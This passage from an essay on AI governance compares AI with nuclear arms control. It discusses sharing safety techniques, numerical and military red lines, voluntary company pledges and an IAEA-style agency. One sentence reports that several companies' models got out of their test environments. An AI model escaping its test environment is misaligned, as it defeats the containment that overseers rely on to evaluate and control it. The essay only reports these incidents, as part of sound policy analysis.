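| Protecting model weights | Theft by criminals or other states | Little from general methods, but details may show where to break in |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Release of a model that helps attackers | Ideas about which abilities to look for and how to bring them out |
| Monitoring and stopping agents | Attacks on outside systems | Confidence to run more agents with fewer people |
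| Training models to follow instructions | Behaviour that the developer did not intend | A better product |

The last row has had large commercial effects. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on human judgments of the models' answers, partly to make them more truthful and less harmful. People preferred one such model's answers to those of a model more than a hundred times larger that was not trained this way. A company that shared this method with a competitor would have given away a large advantage.

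Whether sharing a safety technique is worthwhile depends partly on how likely the rival is to cause a disaster. In the payoffs used earlier for the AI race, a country gets 10 for winning safely, −10 if its rival wins safely and −90 for a disaster. Suppose each country has an even chance of winning, and an American technique keeps the risk of disaster at 10 per cent if the United States wins, while the risk is 20 per cent if China wins. Sharing the technique would lower the Chinese figure to 10 per cent. The United States would gain from this as long as China's chance of winning stayed below 72 per cent. If the two risks were 1 and 2 per cent instead, and sharing lowered China's to 1 per cent, the United States would gain only if China's chance of winning stayed below 52 per cent.

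How large officials think the danger is will therefore determine whether they see shared safety work as self-protection or as help for a competitor. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that better safeguards will lead a rival to take on riskier work, much as coded locks made it easier to keep American bombs on allied aircraft.

The planned exchange on testing is so far the clearest official step in this direction, but it has not made the two governments less competitive. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. It would be sensible to share general advice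 on protecting model weights next, because a powerful model stolen from a Chinese company could also harm Americans.

### Can a gradual technology have red lines?

It is harder to find a focal point for AI as simple as "no nuclear weapons." In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz notes that even one crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises by degrees.

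Governments can still agree on a numerical limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Nothing special happens at 150 kilotons, but both governments said they would respect the limit, even though the treaty did not come into force until 1990. Compliance was hard to measure, however. During the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the American estimates misjudged the geology of the Soviet test site. In 1988 the two sides measured explosions at each other's test sites to help settle the dispute. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already uses a round number. It presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A similar number could serve as a focal point for an AI agreement, but as the table of training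 runs shows, it would soon go out of date.

Limits on particular acts are easier to recognise. Biden and Xi's agreement to keep AI from controlling nuclear launches is one, though AI Frontiers suggests it was easy to reach because neither side wanted AI to have that control. The understanding that Bessent described goes further by covering human involvement in every "major military operation", but it doesn't define "major" or "involved". An officer who approves a machine's list of a hundred targets in an hour is involved in each decision, even with less than a minute to consider each target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. A rival would also find it very hard to tell whether a person had really made the decision.

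Restraint can also begin with one side. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, recommends a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, in which one power takes a voluntary step and keeps pressing the others to match it. He thought the European Union was most likely to start. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic took a similar voluntary step by committing to the evaluators without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to match that commitment.

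That promise does not by itself slow anybody down. Coordination on pace would, but it is still a proposal. Most of the other commitments made in 2026 were also voluntary, and the table separates them from legally binding rules.

| Commitment or rule | Who it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Anthropic and OpenAI | None, a company pledge |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six American companies | None, a voluntary accord |
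| Human involvement in major military operations | The United States and China, according to Bessent | None, and no published text |
| Incident reporting laws | AI developers under some American states' laws | Binding in those states |
| Controls on advanced chips | Suppliers of chips or computing power to Chinese customers | Binding under American law |

The usual objection to pledges, which Kluth raises, is that each competitor must assume the others could cheat. Evaluators inside a company make cheating harder to hide if they can publish their findings and the company cannot remove them at will. They could also do harm by revealing too much, since companies in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model take less care when they know a rival is close behind. Evaluators would do better to report whether a company is keeping its safety promises without revealing how capable its unreleased models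 are. Daley wants monitors of computing power to make the same separation. None of this binds companies in China, where restraint would require a separate decision by the companies or their government.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have also pointed to the IAEA as a model. The IAEA, founded in 1957, keeps accounts of uranium and plutonium and sends inspectors to check that none has gone missing from civilian plants. An AI agency might keep similar accounts of advanced chips and inspect the largest data centres. No such agency exists. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it assesses research and has no inspectors.

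Horowitz objects that the nuclear system is essentially an export cartel, which needs to control something nobody else can get. The closest thing AI has to plutonium is advanced chips, most of which come from one Taiwanese manufacturer that depends on machines from one Dutch firm. But smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, which is also learning to make its own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. Horowitz would rather rely on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg similarly call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap.

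These arguments are strong against an agency that tries to stop AI from spreading, but weaker against one that monitors only the largest training runs, which will need huge numbers of chips for some time. Horowitz himself accepts that export controls buy time, and governments could use that time to build a monitoring system. Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in chips, though he was defending his own government's restrictions at the time.

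A September 2026 Foreign Affairs article, which Minval published in Russian translation, argued that people who want to copy the nuclear nonproliferation system also overrate its success. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under intense American pressure. Sweden and Switzerland dropped theirs because of the cost, and Israeli air strikes destroyed those of Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to build bombs and did so. By this account, inspectors mattered less than the willingness of powerful states to pressure weaker ones.

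That pressure would be missing in the most important AI cases, because the countries to restrain are the powerful ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, but not in the five that it recognises as nuclear powers. An AI agency that exempted the leading countries in the same way would leave out the United States and China.

Supporters of an agency can answer that the IAEA learned from failure. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a secret Iraqi nuclear weapons programme that routine visits to declared sites had missed. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. But this reform followed a war and an alarming discovery, and according to the Foreign Affairs article, AI probably has not yet produced anything that would create lasting political pressure. OpenAI,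 Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that models got out of test environments, but the incidents have so far caused no large-scale damage. The article contrasts this with Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which left nobody in doubt about the danger of the bomb.

Speed is another difficulty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 25 years after the first atomic explosions. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn that AI laboratories can now change global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules.

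Gibbons is more interested in who makes the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She finds the nuclear comparison useful as a warning against leaving such decisions to one person. But she also quotes the Foreign Affairs article's point that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to releasing a powerful capability to the public. She thinks the US government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and that talk of a new Manhattan Project works against that.

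LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, also think that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The IAEA's methods support this view, because its inspectors start from each country's records of its nuclear material and check whether they are accurate. An AI agency would need similar national records of chips, large training runs and incidents, but American federal law does not yet require companies to report even the incidents.
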